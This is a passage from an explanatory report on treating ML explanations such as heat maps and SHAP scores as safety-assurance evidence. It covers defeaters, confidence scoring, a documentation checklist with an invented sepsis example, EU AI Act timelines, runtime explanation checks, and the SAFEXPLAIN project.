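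The bar exam experiment supports her case, because anyone shown the model's rule would have seen the discrimination at once. An interpretable model also satisfies premise 3 automatically, but not premise 5, since a reader can misunderstand a suppressor's weight even in a model with two features. Her proposal also depends on having a good interpretable model. The ventilator network outscored logistic regression, and developers who choose the network should give an assessor evidence that they tried hard to close that gap. A short list of rules is not a realistic way to find stop signs in video.

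An assurance team should use an interpretable model where one performs well enough. Otherwise, it should rely on tests and proofs, and use explanations to decide where to look for faults. An explanation that reveals no fault should add only as much confidence as the measured error rates of the explanation method and its reviewers justify.

### Writing doubts into the argument as defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason for doubting a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Writing defeaters into the argument prevents a team from presenting a heat map without its known weaknesses. Suppose the claim is "The detector does not rely on junctions to find stop signs", and the evidence is that reviewers checked heat maps for 300 images and saw no junction highlighted.

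| Defeater | What it attacks | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses signs that stand away from junctions | The claim | Tests on such signs, and images with the junction edited out |
| The heat maps look the same whether or not a detector uses junctions | The evidence | A planted-shortcut test |
| Reviewers overlook highlighting spread over a large area | The step from evidence to claim | The reviewers' measured detection rate for such shortcuts |
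| Few of the 300 images show roads at night | The step from evidence to claim | A separate sample of night images |

A defeater should be specific enough for a test to settle it. "Heat maps may be unreliable" is too vague, because no test result would remove the doubt. If a defeater is true, it may make the claim false, or it may only remove the heat maps' support for the claim, which may still stand on the tests with edited images. If the team cannot obtain night images, it can limit the claim to daylight or leave the defeater in the argument as a residual doubt that the assessor has to accept or reject.

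Published assurance cases contain many defeaters. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) counted 146 claims, 105 defeaters and 9 residual defeaters in a case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. A case for a ventilator had 113 claims, 81 defeaters and 37 residual defeaters. A team that looks harder will find more doubts, so a high count does not mean the system is weak. The share of defeaters answered is also a poor measure of confidence, because one open doubt about whether the heat maps reflect the detector can outweigh 50 answered doubts about image formats.

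### Scoring confidence in numbers

Some methods calculate a confidence score for the top claim from scores for each item of evidence. Diemert and Weber compare three. The first uses a Bayesian network, in which the user gives each item a probability and decides how strongly it affects the claim above. The second, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, separately records how acceptable a claim is and how sure the user is of that judgement, so it can distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence. The third is their own method, Certus, which lets users choose from nine verbal levels ranging from "reject" to "certain".

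The result can depend heavily on how the user combines the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team has 95% belief in its test results and gives them a weight of 0.9, and has 70% belief in its heat maps and gives them a weight of 0.2. If the claim needs both items, the usual formula (known as noisy-AND) is

belief = (1 − *L*) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.05) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.30),

where *L* is the chance that the claim is false even if both items hold. With *L* = 5%, the belief is 85%, compared with 91% if the team leaves the heat maps out. If either item could support the claim alone, the team would use noisy-OR:

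belief = 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.70).

This gives 87.5%, compared with 85.5% without the heat maps, so the same evidence lowers confidence under one formula and raises it under the other. The team has to justify its choice of formula and weights, because otherwise the score will only make the team's opinion look more precise than it is.

Practitioners also worry about the extra work. For an argument with about 350 elements, Diemert and Weber estimate 13 hours for Certus, 14 for the Bayesian network and 26 for the Dempster–Shafer method. They based these estimates on assumptions rather than timing anyone. They assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence, 30 seconds for each judgement about how to combine it, and software defaults for four out of five cases. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that somebody signed a document, but it is too short to decide whether a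 heat map is faithful.

The estimates also don't show whether the scores are right. A team can replace guesses with measurements where it has them, such as the reviewers' acceptance rates, and vary the remaining numbers over a reasonable range. If the top claim passes only when the heat maps receive a high weight, the assessor should ask for an intervention test instead.

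## Documenting explanations and keeping them valid

An assessor can question how much weight a team gives its heat maps only if the team has recorded how it produced them. The record should let an outsider repeat the calculation and challenge the conclusion. The software settings are enough to repeat the calculation, but to challenge the conclusion, the outsider also needs to know why the team chose those 300 patients.

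### A checklist for attributions

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* turns its five choices into a ten-item reporting checklist, which it offers as a proposal and not as a standard:

- R1 to R3 cover the question: the model and the output it explains, what counts as a feature and how the team displays the scores, and the baseline or background data.
- R4 to R7 cover the method: what it means to remove a feature, the path or sampling design, the axioms that hold, and the approximation error with its random seeds.
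- R8 to R10 cover the evidence: a randomisation test, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

Leaving one item out of the record can change the verdict. Suppose a patient's heart rate raises a network's raw score from 4 to 5, which raises the predicted probability from 0.982 to 0.993. If the acceptance criterion is a contribution of at least 0.02, the model passes on the raw score but fails on the probability, so the record has to state which output the explanation refers to (R1). Display settings matter too (R2), because blanking out all low values in a heat map can hide a faint reliance on the background.

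One of the checklist's completed examples explains a model of loan defaults, using exact SHAP for decision trees and 1,000 reference records from the training data. The example reports that its scores have no sampling error, which is true only for those 1,000 records. Anyone who draws a different 1,000 will get slightly different scores, so the team should store the list of records or the seed that produced it.

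The example also has no requirement, no pass mark and no reason for choosing that borrower. An assurance case needs all three, though a research paper may not. It also needs the versions of the model and data, the names and roles of the reviewers, and any results that went against the claim.

### A completed record

The record below is for a requirement on a model that recommends whether to give patients with sepsis a vasopressor. The requirement and all the figures are invented.

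| Entry | Content | Checklist item |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The model must use lactate. The hazard is that it fails to recommend the drug to a patient in shock | None |
| Model and output | Version 2.3, an ensemble of decision trees, with the file's checksum; the output is a score from 0 to 1, before the threshold | R1 |
| Feature | Lactate in millimoles per litre, grouped with the "not measured" flag; signed scores, no smoothing | R2 |
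| Background data | 1,000 patients drawn at random from version 7 of the training data (seed 42); list stored | R3 |
| Method | Interventional SHAP, exact for trees, with the software version; satisfies the four Shapley axioms | R4 to R6 |
| Sampling error | With five other background samples, between 286 and 290 of the 300 patients pass | R7 |
| Checks | Scores for lactate fall almost to zero after training on shuffled labels; replacing high lactate with a normal value lowers the output for 291 patients; small measurement errors change no verdict | R8, R9 |
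| Known weakness | Lactate and blood pressure are correlated, so SHAP runs the model on some unrealistic patients | R10 |
| Cases | 300 patients with lactate above 4, one record each, drawn at random from the hospital's 2025 admissions (seed 17); none used in development | None |
| Acceptance criterion | Fixed on 3 March 2026, before anyone computed a score: lactate contributes at least +0.02 in at least 90% of such patients, at 95% confidence | None |
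| Result | 288 of 300 pass (96%, and at least 93% at 95% confidence), so the model meets the criterion | None |
| Results against the claim | Nine of the 12 failures are among the 40 patients with liver failure, of whom only 31 pass (78%) | None |
| Reviewers | Two intensive-care consultants, independent of the developers, examined the 12 failures | None |

The result for liver failure is the most useful entry for an assessor. The liver helps clear lactate from the blood, so a high level in these patients may not mean shock, and the model may be right to give it less weight. The team should not exclude these 40 patients and report that 257 of the other 260 pass, because it would be choosing the exclusion after seeing the results. It should instead write a new criterion for patients without liver failure and test it on a fresh sample.

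The record supports only the claim that the model uses lactate, not a claim about the direction of its effect.

An outsider who repeats the analysis may get different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests first checking that both analyses explain the same output and define features the same way, then comparing their background data and how they treat missing features, and finally measuring the approximation error. The two results contradict each other only if all of these match.

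### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI systems, and its strictest duties for products apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, identify three layers of duties to explain:

- Under Article 11 and Annex IV, providers prepare technical documentation on the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability.
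- Under Articles 13 and 14, they supply instructions that cover the system's limits, how to interpret its outputs, and human oversight.
- Under Article 86, organisations that use certain high-risk systems to support decisions must give the people affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 11 of the EU AI Act is the provision closest to an assurance case. The amended text on EUR-Lex requires documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information to assess it. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. An explanation could be evidence in this documentation, while Article 86 requires the system's user to provide explanations.

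In 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates depend on the type of system.

| Type of system | Example | Articles 11, 13 and 14 apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Section A of Annex I | Medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Products under Section B of Annex I | Cars, aircraft, machinery | Not directly |

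The ventilator network would probably belong in the second row if a manufacturer sold it as a medical device. The manufacturer could still end up with fewer duties, because the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where medical-device law and similar laws already give equal protection. The stop-sign detector belongs in the third row, where the AI Act leaves the detailed requirements to the rules for each type of product.

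The start date for Article 86 is less clear. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a compliance company's copy of the amended provision, shows that the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules for classifying those systems do not apply until December 2027. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether anyone can use the right before then.

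Manufacturers also have little official guidance on what would be enough. The Act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

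### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods against these provisions. They marked each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and decided which properties each provision requires. ChatGPT proposed the first marks, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. Each category's score is the weighted average of its marks divided by 5, and a method's score is the average of its category scores. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5.

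Under Article 86, SHAP gets 5 and 5 for the two required kinds of faithfulness (naming only features that matter, and missing none of them). It gets 4 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation, which has half weight, and 3 for using few features. Its score is therefore

*S* = ⅓ × [(1 + 1)/2 + (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.5 + 0.6] = 0.80.

SHAP came first under all three sets of provisions. RuleSHAP, which came second twice, uses SHAP scores to extract if-then rules from a model.

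| Provision | SHAP | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 |

Sovrano and colleagues intend the scores as a guide to promising methods and warn that they are not proof of legal compliance. A method's marks are meaningful only in comparison with those of the other nine. The scale also inflates every method's score, because even the lowest mark, "not exhibited", contributes 0.2.

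SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are hard to defend, because even exactly computed SHAP scores can be zero for features that matter. Reducing both marks from 5 to 4 would lower its score under Article 11 from 0.76 to 0.71, putting it behind RuleSHAP. The researchers found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but they did not vary the marks. A manufacturer can use the study to shortlist methods, but SHAP's high score there is not evidence that its explanations of a particular detector are faithful.

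### Medical and aviation regulators

In 2024 the FDA, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and Health Canada published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies define explainability as the degree to which the logic behind an output can be explained in a way a person can understand, and they ask manufacturers to communicate that logic when it is available. The principles cover what users need to know, but they don't include a test that an explanation must pass to count as verification evidence.

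The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to treating explanations as evidence. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes explanations for users during operation from explanations for the engineers, certifiers and investigators who examine a system before or after it operates. The AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. According to EUR-Lex, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules, without interfering with existing authorities and procedures.

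### When the evidence expires

An explanation describes one version of a model on one set of cases. Evidence based on it can become invalid even if the model doesn't change, because each of the five premises can become false.

| Change | Premise at risk | What the team should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New medical evidence about a feature | Meeting the requirement controls the hazard | The hazard analysis and the requirement |
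| Retraining, even on the same data | The explanation is faithful to the model in use | The full analysis, on cases not used in training |
| New laboratory equipment, or a new way to fill in missing values | The explanation is faithful, and the cases are representative | The input checks, then the full analysis |
| A new hospital or a different mix of patients | The cases represent the operating domain | The analysis on a fresh sample |

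The lactate record shows how a change in the patient population can overturn a result. The model failed the criterion for 22.5% of patients with liver failure and 1.2% of the others. Patients with liver failure were 13% of the sample, so the overall failure rate was 4%. If the hospital opened a liver unit and their share rose to half, the rate would be about 12%, above the criterion's 10% limit. The team can calculate in advance that the evidence will stop being valid when their share passes about 41%, where the estimated rate reaches 10%. Because these rates come from a small sample, the team should repeat the analysis well before then.

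Updating the background data can also change the scores. If the average lactate rises from 2 to 3, lactate's SHAP score in a linear model falls by a third for a patient with a lactate of 5, although the model's prediction for that patient is unchanged. Teams should rerun the analysis with both the old and new background data to see whether a change in scores comes from the model or the data.

Some of these changes have legal consequences. Under the amended AI Act, manufacturers can keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if they sold the first unit of that model before the relevant date and have not significantly changed its design since. This gives them a reason to avoid changing an old model, even when retraining would make it safer. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices can ask the FDA to authorise a plan that lists future changes to a model and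 describes how they will test each one. Such a plan would be a good place to set the acceptance criterion for explanations before retraining.

### Checking explanations while the system runs

Software can also check the explanation for each prediction while the model is in use. Ayoub, Natalino and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Explanation-Based Runtime Verification for Trustworthy ML-driven Optical Networks*. Their model predicts whether a signal sent along a given optical-fibre route will arrive in good enough condition, and the dangerous error is to approve a bad route.

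The software first flags the predictions about which the model is least certain, up to 5% of the total. For each one, it computes SHAP scores and takes the four features with the largest. It then lets the decision go ahead only if the scores pass two checks:

1. The four scores must support the decision. If φ₁ to φ₄ are their contributions towards approval, φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + φ₄ must be positive for an approval and negative for a refusal.
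2. The explanation must fit the physics. At least one of the four features must be the length of the route, the number of fibre spans or the modulation order (how densely the signal packs its data). A high value of any of these makes transmission harder, so it must not count in favour of approval.

If either check fails, the software defers the decision to a person or a cautious fallback. Ayoub and colleagues compared this with deferring every flagged prediction. They used 30,000 routes from each of two public datasets and averaged the results over five random splits. The table shows the results when 5% of predictions were flagged.

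| Dataset and rule | Loss of automation | Change in rate of bad routes approved | Change in rate of good routes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, defer all flagged | 6.5% | −87% | −100% |
| First, explanation checks | 0.9% | −90% | +0.7% |
| Second, defer all flagged | 5.1% | −79% | −96% |
| Second, explanation checks | 1.8% | −81% | +2% |

These are relative changes. They imply that the explanation checks reduced the share of bad routes approved from about 3.5% to 0.4% in the first dataset and from about 1.6% to 0.3% in the second, while deferring far fewer decisions.

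The advantage in the third column is misleading, though. The explanation checks defer only some of the flagged predictions, so they cannot stop more wrong approvals than deferring all of them. Their rate is lower because deferring everything also removes many correct refusals from the calculation. Judging by the last column, the checks appear to have deferred almost nothing but approvals. Deferring every uncertain approval without computing explanations would be simpler and would stop at least as many wrong approvals. Ayoub and colleagues do not report how much this would reduce automation, so readers cannot tell how much the explanations contributed.

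They call the method a proof of concept. It examines only uncertain predictions, so it misses wrong approvals made with high confidence. But unlike an explanation in a verification report, a runtime check can be judged by the errors it stops, even if engineers doubt that the SHAP scores are faithful. In an assurance case, the check therefore belongs with the operational safeguards, supported by error counts with and without it.

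### What SAFEXPLAIN delivered

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, aimed to make deep learning certifiable in cars, trains and spacecraft. Much of what it calls explanation is monitoring of this kind. The project's report to the European Commission on its first 18 months, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, describes methods for judging whether a prediction can be trusted. These methods detect inputs unlike the training data (such as a dog, when the system learned to identify only people), inputs on which the model is unreliable, and inputs with too little information, such as overlapping objects.

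The project's main product is a software platform, which SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released with functions for supervision, diagnostics and safety control, and with "toy" examples from all three sectors. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a design in which the learned component influences a decision but does not make it alone.

The Italian company AIKO built a system that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from camera images while another spacecraft approaches it. In a live simulation, the team introduced sensor noise, image delays and disturbances to the model. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports that the diagnostics detected all of them.

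The automotive system drives a car in the CARLA simulator. According to SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), learned components detect lanes and objects, fixed rules determine when to brake, and a separate program monitors the quality of perception. For rail, AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a plan to detect people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors. The project's published results for rail include one of the toy examples and the rail scenarios in exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), which defines test scenarios for all three sectors.

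Engineers can reuse the platform and the scenarios, but the demonstrations are weak evidence about how often the monitors would fail. AIKO's summary omits the numbers of injected faults and false alarms. Even if the diagnostics had detected all of 20 randomly chosen faults, they could still miss up to 14% of similar ones. The project also planned a review by outside certification experts, according to CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*. The most useful parts of such a review for an assessor would be the experts' objections and the team's answers.
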